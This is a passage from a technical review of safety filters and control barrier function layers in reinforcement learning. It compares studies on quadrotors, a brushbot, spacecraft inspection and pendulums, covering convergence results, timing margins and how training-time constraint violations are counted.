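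Emam and colleagues report no safety violations in these experiments. The unknown disturbance suited a Gaussian process that takes only the state as input, because the controlled car, unlike the pendulum in Cheng and colleagues' task, responded to its action exactly as the model predicted. The safety theorem also assumes that the action varies continuously with the state. When the action is instead held constant during each control step, Emam and colleagues rely on the step being sufficiently short. If the agent chooses actions too slowly for this, they suggest keeping its proposed action fixed and solving the quadratic program more often, but they leave this to future work.

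In the same paper, agents trained with the layer learned to give low values to the areas around the training obstacles, and these values did not transfer to new layouts. A modular version changes the critic's target. The critic still learns from executed actions, but the target estimates the value of the next state as if the layer would not correct the agent's next proposed action. The layer still filters the actions the agent actually takes, so the change doesn't make training less safe. The table gives the share of 200 new layouts in which each agent reached its goal without further training.

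| Training method | Wheeled robot | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without obstacles or layer | 81% | 87% |
| Modular version | 63% | 69% |
| Differentiable layer | 17% | 52% |
| Ordinary layer | 21% | 34% |

### Filtering, penalties and safe starts

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the effects of a safety filter on PPO in more detail. Their filter is predictive and has no barrier function. At each decision, it checks whether a sequence of actions starting with the proposed one can lead to a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. If such a sequence exists, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that allows one.

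One study tested three changes to training, separately and together: filtering the actions, penalizing the squared size of each correction, and starting episodes only from states where the filter can find a safe plan. In simulation, a small quadrotor had to fly a figure eight in five seconds at 50 Hz. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the quadrotor could not track it perfectly without breaking them. Each method had five training runs, and the tests used 100 starting states with the filter on.

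Combining all three changes worked best. With this combination, 0.22% of training steps broke a constraint, compared with 82.8% for plain PPO and 67.0% for PPO with the most effective penalty on violations. The remaining violations came from slack in the filter. At 50 Hz, 0.22% is still about 400 steps per hour of training.

The final return improved less, by up to 7.3% over plain PPO and 2.0% over the best version with a violation penalty. Chattering, measured by how quickly the motor commands changed, fell by up to 75% compared with plain PPO but by only 7.8% compared with the smoothest penalized version. Much of the smoothness therefore comes from learning to stay away from the limits, which a penalty can teach without a filter.

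Plain PPO needed 2.5 times as many steps as agents with filtering and safe starts to pass a return of 200, out of a maximum of 250. But a step with all three changes took five times as long to compute, so by that measure the faster learning did not save computing time in this simulation. Needing fewer steps matters more on a real machine, where each step takes a fixed time and can cause damage.

For the hardware test, the agents trained in a more detailed simulation and then flew a real Crazyflie quadrotor at 25 Hz without further learning. The best filtered agent had up to 20% more return than plain PPO and up to 35% less chattering. Compared with an agent penalized for violations, its return was only 1.5% higher and its commands changed 7% faster. The filter used a model-error bound of 0.0515, but the largest measured error was 0.1267, so its formal guarantee did not cover all the measured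 errors.

The lessons about storing proposed actions and penalizing corrections also apply to barrier layers, because they don't depend on how the filter finds a safe action. As in CBF-RL, removing the filter after training led to violations, even with the penalty. Starting episodes in safe states also helps, consistent with Hamilton's finding that safe starts could account for much of RL-CBF's apparent advantage. But it is harder to check that a start is safe with a barrier layer. A predictive filter's plan shows that the system can stay safe from the starting state, whereas a solution to a one-step quadratic program shows this only if the barrier is valid.

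The measured violation rates and computing times don't carry over. A barrier layer is usually faster, but it looks only one step ahead.

### Does filtering limit the final performance?

Researchers disagree about how filtering affects learning in the long run. *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) states that projecting actions onto a safe set undermines any convergence guarantee of the learning algorithm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach.

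The proof by Oh and colleagues starts from the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe forever. An action is safe if it keeps the system in this set. A perfect filter φ turns every unsafe action into some safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. The agent can therefore still execute any safe action, simply by proposing it. For any estimate V of the value of the next state,

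max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

On the left, s′ is the state after φ(s, a), and on the right it is the state after a. The two sides are equal for every V, so the filtered problem and the safe version of the original problem have the same optimal values. A nearly optimal policy for the filtered problem is also nearly optimal among all safe policies, as long as the filter stays on.

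The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the system nor the filter changes over time. Under these assumptions, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges with the filter. The algorithm's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold, according to the proof in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

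The two claims can both be right because they concern different learners. A learner that stores its proposed actions and treats the filter as part of the environment keeps its guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros et al., 2020) points out that the projected policy is in general not guaranteed to be optimal if learning ignores the projection.

Suttle and colleagues avoid projection by sampling only from the allowed actions. If C(x) is the set of allowed actions at state x, the policy's density becomes

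π_C(u | x) = π(u | x)/π(C(x) | x) for u in C(x), and zero elsewhere.

The policy never proposes an unsafe action, so there is no aliasing. A policy gradient method provably converges to stationary points, where the gradient is zero, but such a point may still be far from the best policy.

The theorem's assumptions are also strong. The agent must know C(x), and the volume of C(x) must never fall below a positive minimum. The volume condition fails for a cart at the edge of a stopping-distance barrier, where full braking is the only allowed action. The theorem also requires that the states reachable in one step fill a positive volume of the state space. With deterministic dynamics, a mass with a position, a velocity and a single force can reach only a curve in one step. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the paper's own pendulum and quadrotor experiments, which have twice as many state variables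 as actions.

In the quadrotor experiment, which used a control step of 0.1 s, PPO that sampled actions from the allowed set flew around an obstacle and reached the goal. PPO with projection stayed safe but failed to reach the goal when the obstacle lay directly between it and the start. Aliasing may have contributed, because the layer cancels the push towards the obstacle and the data don't show how much of that push had no effect. But the two agents also used different probability distributions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of projection.

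Oh and colleagues trained SAC with safety filters on two simulated driving tasks, with five random seeds. The filters relied on learned safety values and a learned fallback policy, and the final return matched or exceeded that of SAC without a filter. These filters only approximate a perfect one, so the results support the practical conclusion more than they test the theorem.

A safety layer that uses a Gaussian process (GP) breaks the fixed-filter assumption whenever the GP changes. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem because their filter learns alongside the policy. They hold the filter fixed during each PPO update and use the probabilities of the proposed actions. On a simulated humanoid robot that had to avoid an obstacle while walking, this gave a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. They say that Oh and colleagues' theorem does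 not guarantee performance with a learned filter, because the filter is only approximate.

### Is a tightened layer still permissive enough?

A barrier layer with margins for timing error rejects some safe actions, so it is not a perfect filter. The same proof still works if "safe" means "allowed by the tightened layer", provided that the layer is fixed and always allows at least one action. The agent can then reach the best return among policies that satisfy the tightened condition. How much return it loses compared with the best safe policy depends on the task and on how the designer adds the margin.

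Even without a timing margin, the barrier rate η can reduce the agent's discounted reward. For example, a cart whose speed the agent sets directly, up to 5 m/s at 10 Hz, can stop at any decision. A perfect filter therefore has η = 1, and the cart can go from 1 m to 10 cm from the wall in two decisions. With η = 0.1, it needs 22. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per decision, a reward for arriving is worth 98% of its full value with η = 1 and 80% with η = 0.1.

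A timing margin can make this much worse if the designer simply adds a buffer r to the right-hand side of the barrier condition, as in the zero-order method. When h is below r/η, the condition then forces the system to retreat. A small η therefore greatly enlarges the area that the agent can't use. The designer can avoid this by applying the original condition to h − r instead:

h(next) − r ≥ (1 − η)[h − r].

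If the system starts with h ≥ r, this keeps h at least r at every decision, which is enough to keep the system safe between decisions. The table shows how close the mass from the earlier sampling example can stay to its limit with η = 0.1 at 10 Hz and the converted value, η = 0.021, at 50 Hz.

| How the designer calculates r | Control rate | r | Closest distance, buffer added | Closest distance, barrier shifted |
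|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the maximum speed | 10 Hz | 0.10 m | 1.0 m | 0.10 m |
| From the maximum speed | 50 Hz | 0.02 m | 0.96 m | 0.02 m |
| From the maximum acceleration | 10 Hz | 0.025 m | 0.25 m | 0.025 m |
| From the maximum acceleration | 50 Hz | 0.001 m | 0.05 m | 0.001 m |

If the designer calculates r from the maximum speed and adds it as a buffer, a faster control loop barely helps because r and η shrink together. With a shifted barrier and an acceleration-based margin, the loss at 50 Hz is only a millimetre.

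For a pendulum that only has to balance upright, even a fairly wide margin doesn't necessarily reduce the best return, because the pendulum can balance without going near the limit. For a robot that takes the shortest path around an obstacle, any margin makes the path longer. If the goal itself lies inside the margin, the agent can't reach it, however long it trains.

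## What violations have been recorded during training, and when were they counted?

Most studies that train an agent behind a safety layer report few violations or none. Nearly all of these results come from simulation, and several were counted in tests after training rather than during it. Only one of the studies compared below trained its agent on a real machine, and that machine left its safe set.

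### A robot that had to learn its own model

Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested a discrete-time barrier layer that starts without a model in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*. They used a brushbot, a robot that stands on brushes instead of wheels and moves when two motors vibrate them. No simulator of it is available because its motion depends on the floor and the condition of the brushes. The robot had to learn to drive to the centre of a square without leaving the square, which ran from −1.2 to 1.2 along each axis.

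Motion-capture cameras measured the robot's position and heading at every control step, 0.3 seconds apart. For the first 300 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, the robot took random actions from those the layer allowed. The algorithm updated its model after every decision and its policy every 50 seconds. It then stopped learning, and the robot followed the final policy.

Because a brushbot can only drive forwards, it can get stuck facing an edge. Each barrier therefore depends on the heading as well as the position. For the left edge it is

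h = x + 1.2 − 0.1|θ|,

where θ is the heading in radians and is zero when the robot faces right. A robot facing directly away from the left edge may go right up to it, but one facing the edge must stay 0.31 away. A negative barrier value therefore doesn't always mean that the robot was outside the square.

The learned model predicts a change of state Δ that is linear in the action. To keep the set of allowed actions convex even for curved barriers, Ohnishi and colleagues use a stricter condition:

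∇h·Δ ≥ −ηh + (ν/2)‖Δ‖² + ρ.

Here ν is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of h can change, and ρ allows for the model's prediction error. The predicted next value of h is at least h + ∇h·Δ − (ν/2)‖Δ‖², so every action that passes the stricter test also satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition, as long as the prediction error stays within its limit. The left-hand side is linear in the action and the right-hand side is convex, so the allowed actions form a convex set. On the brushbot, η was 0.1.

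Ohnishi and colleagues consider violations inevitable without an initial model, so their theorem is about recovering from them. It assumes that every update brings the model's parameters closer to values that fit the data, and that some action always satisfies the layer's condition. Under these assumptions, a system that starts near the safe set with a nearly correct model stays near the set, and under a further condition it returns to the set after a violation.

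The results on the robot match this modest claim. During exploration, the brushbot stayed inside the square most of the time. Plots of the four barrier values show some violations, and the robot recovered before they became large. The paper doesn't report their number, depth or duration. Some may have been deliberate, because whenever the robot got stuck, the procedure turned it inwards and ignored the barrier condition. The paper has no comparison run without the layer, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations the layer prevented. The final policy reached the centre within 16 decisions, or about five seconds, and the robot found its way back after being pushed away.

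The same paper tests recovery in a simulation of a quadrotor's vertical motion, with a control step of 0.02 s and η = 0.01. The layer uses the simulator's own update equation and only has to learn its three coefficients. After 1,000 random decisions, Ohnishi and colleagues made the thrust five times as effective, which they call an extreme situation. With their learning rule, the quadrotor returned to the safe set and the coefficients converged to the new values. With a GP, the quadrotor seemed to approach the safe set only slowly. They again plot the trajectories but don't count violations.

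### Spacecraft inspection under many constraints

Spacecraft inspection gives the layer many constraints to enforce at once. An active spacecraft flies around a passive one until it has viewed nearly all of its surface. In *Safe Spacecraft Inspection via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Discrete Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments on a simulated version of this task, enforcing each constraint separately, all of them together, or none. The agent could complete the inspection while keeping to the constraints. The layer could also reduce the number of steps needed to learn a good policy, but some constraints increased fuel use.

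Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, let the agent control the spacecraft's orientation as well as its motion. They used the continuous-time condition and thirteen barrier functions, which include the following requirements:

- The spacecraft must stay between 15 m and 800 m from the target.
- It must slow down as it approaches, and never exceed 5 m/s along any axis.
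- If its thrusters fail, it must not drift into the target within 500 seconds.
- Its sensor must point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun.
- Its battery must stay charged, and one monitored side must not overheat.

The agent makes a decision every 10 s, which keeps the number of decisions per episode low. Dunlap and colleagues found this interval too long for the layer, whose theory assumes continuous operation, so the layer and the simulated state update every 1 s. Between the agent's decisions, the layer starts from its own previous output instead of the agent's proposal. A correction therefore persists until the agent decides again.

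The faster layer greatly reduces how far the spacecraft can overshoot a distance limit between updates. One thruster accelerates the 12 kg spacecraft at about 0.083 m/s². If the spacecraft is inside the limit at two successive updates, the earlier formula a_maxΔt²/8 gives a maximum overshoot between them of about 1 m with a 10 s hold and 1 cm with a 1 s hold.

Dunlap and colleagues used PPO to train ten agents with the layer and ten without it. Each agent made 5 million decisions, equivalent to about 1.6 years of flight. At the start of training, agents without the layer violated at least one constraint for almost the entire episode, but they gradually learned to avoid most violations. Agents with the layer kept a violation rate close to zero throughout training.

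These training curves come from periodic evaluations, so they don't count every violation during training. They also show the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values. If fewer than a quarter of the values included violations, the curve would be zero.

After training, Dunlap and colleagues ran each agent on the same 100 test cases and reported the ordinary mean, so that rare violations would show up. Agents trained with the layer also used it in these tests. The table gives the share of time steps in which agents broke each constraint. Dunlap and colleagues don't say whether a time step lasts one second or ten.

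| Constraint | Without layer | With layer |
|---|---|---|
| Any constraint | 4.736% | 0.215% |
| Slower speed near the target | 4.242% | 0.001% |
| No collision after thruster failure | 0.989% | 0 |
| Sensor away from the Sun | 0.496% | 0 |
| Safe separation | 0.144% | 0 |
| 5 m/s limit, each axis | 0 | 0.061–0.079% |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.007% |

The layer reduced violations by a factor of 22, but it also introduced some that the unfiltered agents never committed. Nearly all the remaining violations were of the 5 m/s speed limit. A second speed limit tightens near the target and is stricter than 5 m/s within 620 m of it. The agents almost never broke this second limit, so they must have been more than 620 m away when they exceeded 5 m/s, although every episode started within 100 m. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the violations to conflicts between constraints, which the layer resolves by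 allowing slack in every constraint except safe separation.

Both groups completed the inspection. Agents with the layer took about 8% longer and used 46% more fuel.

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation without safety constraints, then used them to fly quadrotors in a cage, imitating the motion of spacecraft. They added the barrier layer only for the flights, and the policies did not change during them.

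### A safe set that grows during training

Both spacecraft studies use hand-designed barriers, which can be so cautious that they keep the agent from the best states. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) start with a small safe set and enlarge it as the agent learns.

The method needs a few hand-designed backup controllers, each of which can keep the system inside a small backup set indefinitely. At every decision, the layer simulates each backup controller from the current state. A state counts as safe if at least one simulated trajectory reaches a backup set within a fixed time without violating any constraint on the way. The barrier value is approximately the lowest safety margin along the best simulated trajectory.

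A neural network then serves as another backup controller. It trains during the run, and its reward is the barrier value its trajectories achieve, so it learns to bring the system back from more distant states. A badly trained network doesn't weaken the guarantee, because its predictions count only if they end in one of the hand-designed sets, where a hand-designed controller takes over.

The layer checks each predicted trajectory only at points T_s apart, so a trajectory could break a constraint between two checks. Rabiee and Safari allow for this with a margin of

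½ T_s L_x L_h,

where L_x bounds the system's speed through the state space and L_h bounds how much the safety margin can change per unit of distance. Every moment is at most half an interval from the nearest check, so the safety margin can't fall by more than this in between. The calculation covers the predicted motion under the backup controllers. For the real action, which the system holds from one decision to the next, Rabiee and Safari only require a sufficiently short control step. They don't give its length.

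Their test is a simulated pendulum with torque between −1.5 and 1.5. Its angle must stay within about 2.64 radians of upright and its speed within 2 rad/s. The reward is highest at an angle of 0.8 radians, which lies outside the safe set that the two hand-designed controllers provide. They compared three ways of training with SAC:

- SAC without a layer broke the constraints several times.
- SAC with the two fixed backup controllers never did, but it couldn't reach the best angle.
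- SAC with the additional learned controller also had no violations, and it earned more reward once the safe set had grown to include that angle.

The layer uses the pendulum's exact equations, so the test doesn't include model error. Rabiee and Safari don't state how many training runs the violation count covers.

### The studies side by side

The table compares these studies with the main ones from earlier sections. "Not stated" means the paper omits that detail, and a dash means the table gives no value.

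| Study | Condition | Model in layer / system tested | Control step | Physics step | When violations were counted | Result | Simulation or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-CBF | Discrete | Wrong parameters plus GP / same equations, true parameters | Not stated | Same as control step (pendulum) | During training | None | Simulation |
| Ohnishi and colleagues, brushbot | Discrete | Learned during the run / real robot | 0.3 s | None | During training, every 0.3 s | Some, not counted | Trained on hardware |
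| van Wijk and colleagues | Discrete | — | — | — | — | Agent kept to constraints | Simulation |
| Koopman filter | Discrete | Linear model fitted to data / nonlinear simulator | — | — | Evaluation steps at the end of training | 0% to 82.8% of steps | Simulation |
| Emam and colleagues | Continuous | Physical model plus GP / same model plus disturbance | — | — | — | None | Simulation |
| CBF-RL, navigation | Continuous | Single integrator / same | — | — | Per test episode, after training | 1.0% failed with filter, 7.3% without | Simulation |
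| CBF-RL, humanoid | Continuous | Single integrator / walking robot | 0.02 s | 0.005 s | Individual hardware runs described | No rates given | Trained in simulation, tested on hardware |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Continuous | Same equations of motion | 10 s for agent, 1 s for layer | 1 s | Time steps in evaluations | 0.215% of steps in final tests | Simulation |
| Rabiee and Safari | Continuous | Same equations of motion | Not stated | Not stated | During training, instants not stated | None | Simulation |
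| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Predictive, no barrier | Model with error bound / quadrotor | 0.02 s | — | Training steps | 0.22% of steps | Trained in simulation, tested on hardware |

In five of the ten rows, the layer and the simulator use the same equations, apart from wrong parameter values or an added disturbance. Three of these have no model error: the navigation task in CBF-RL, the inspection task of Dunlap and colleagues, and Rabiee and Safari's pendulum. In the RL-CBF pendulum task, the layer and the simulator even share the same discrete update formula. Such tests can show whether the layer works when its assumptions hold, but not how it performs under effects that its equations leave out, such as flexing parts or a delay.

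None of the studies appears to check for violations between updates of its safety layer. Dunlap and colleagues update the simulated state ten times per decision, but their layer also runs at each update. The humanoid simulator already computes three intermediate states between decisions, so recording the lowest barrier value at every physics step would add little work.

The brushbot is the only agent in the table that trained on hardware, and it trained for only five minutes. The humanoid walked and the quadrotor flew with policies that had finished learning in simulation. Vignola and colleagues also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, but without a barrier function.

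### What a count of zero can establish

Suppose each episode has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no violations in n episodes is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. A hundred episodes without a violation are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 3% per episode. At that rate, an hour of training with 360 ten-second episodes would contain about 11 violations on average.

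Failure probability varies between episodes during training. If the episodes are independent, 3/n still bounds their average failure probability, but that average can be low even if the early episodes are dangerous. For example, a run with a 95% chance of a violation in its first episode and no risk afterwards would still have a 5% chance of producing a hundred clean episodes. This matters for a layer with a GP, because the first episode combines an untrained policy with a model that has no data.

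To estimate the risk of a whole training run, including its start, researchers need to repeat the run with new random seeds and count each run once.

| Independent runs without a violation | 95% upper limit on the share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Emam and colleagues reported no violations with ten seeds. For each of their tasks and methods, this result is compatible with a violation in as many as a quarter of all training runs. No violations were reported for RL-CBF or for Rabiee and Safari's pendulum either, but we can't calculate a similar upper limit for them because the number of runs is unknown.

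Counting control steps instead of episodes makes the sample look larger without adding much evidence. An hour at 50 Hz contains 180,000 steps, so a limit of 3/180,000 violations per step still allows three violations per hour. Neighbouring steps are also far from independent.

Rounding can hide rare violations too. In Dunlap and colleagues' final tests, the ten agents with the layer flew 1,000 episodes, or about 326,000 steps if each step lasts ten seconds. One unsafe step would be 0.0003% of the total, which rounds to zero at the precision they report.

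These limits also apply only to the kind of violation the researchers recorded. If the log contained only the states at decision times, 300 runs of the mass in the earlier sampling example would all appear free of violations, and the calculation would put the violation rate below 1%.
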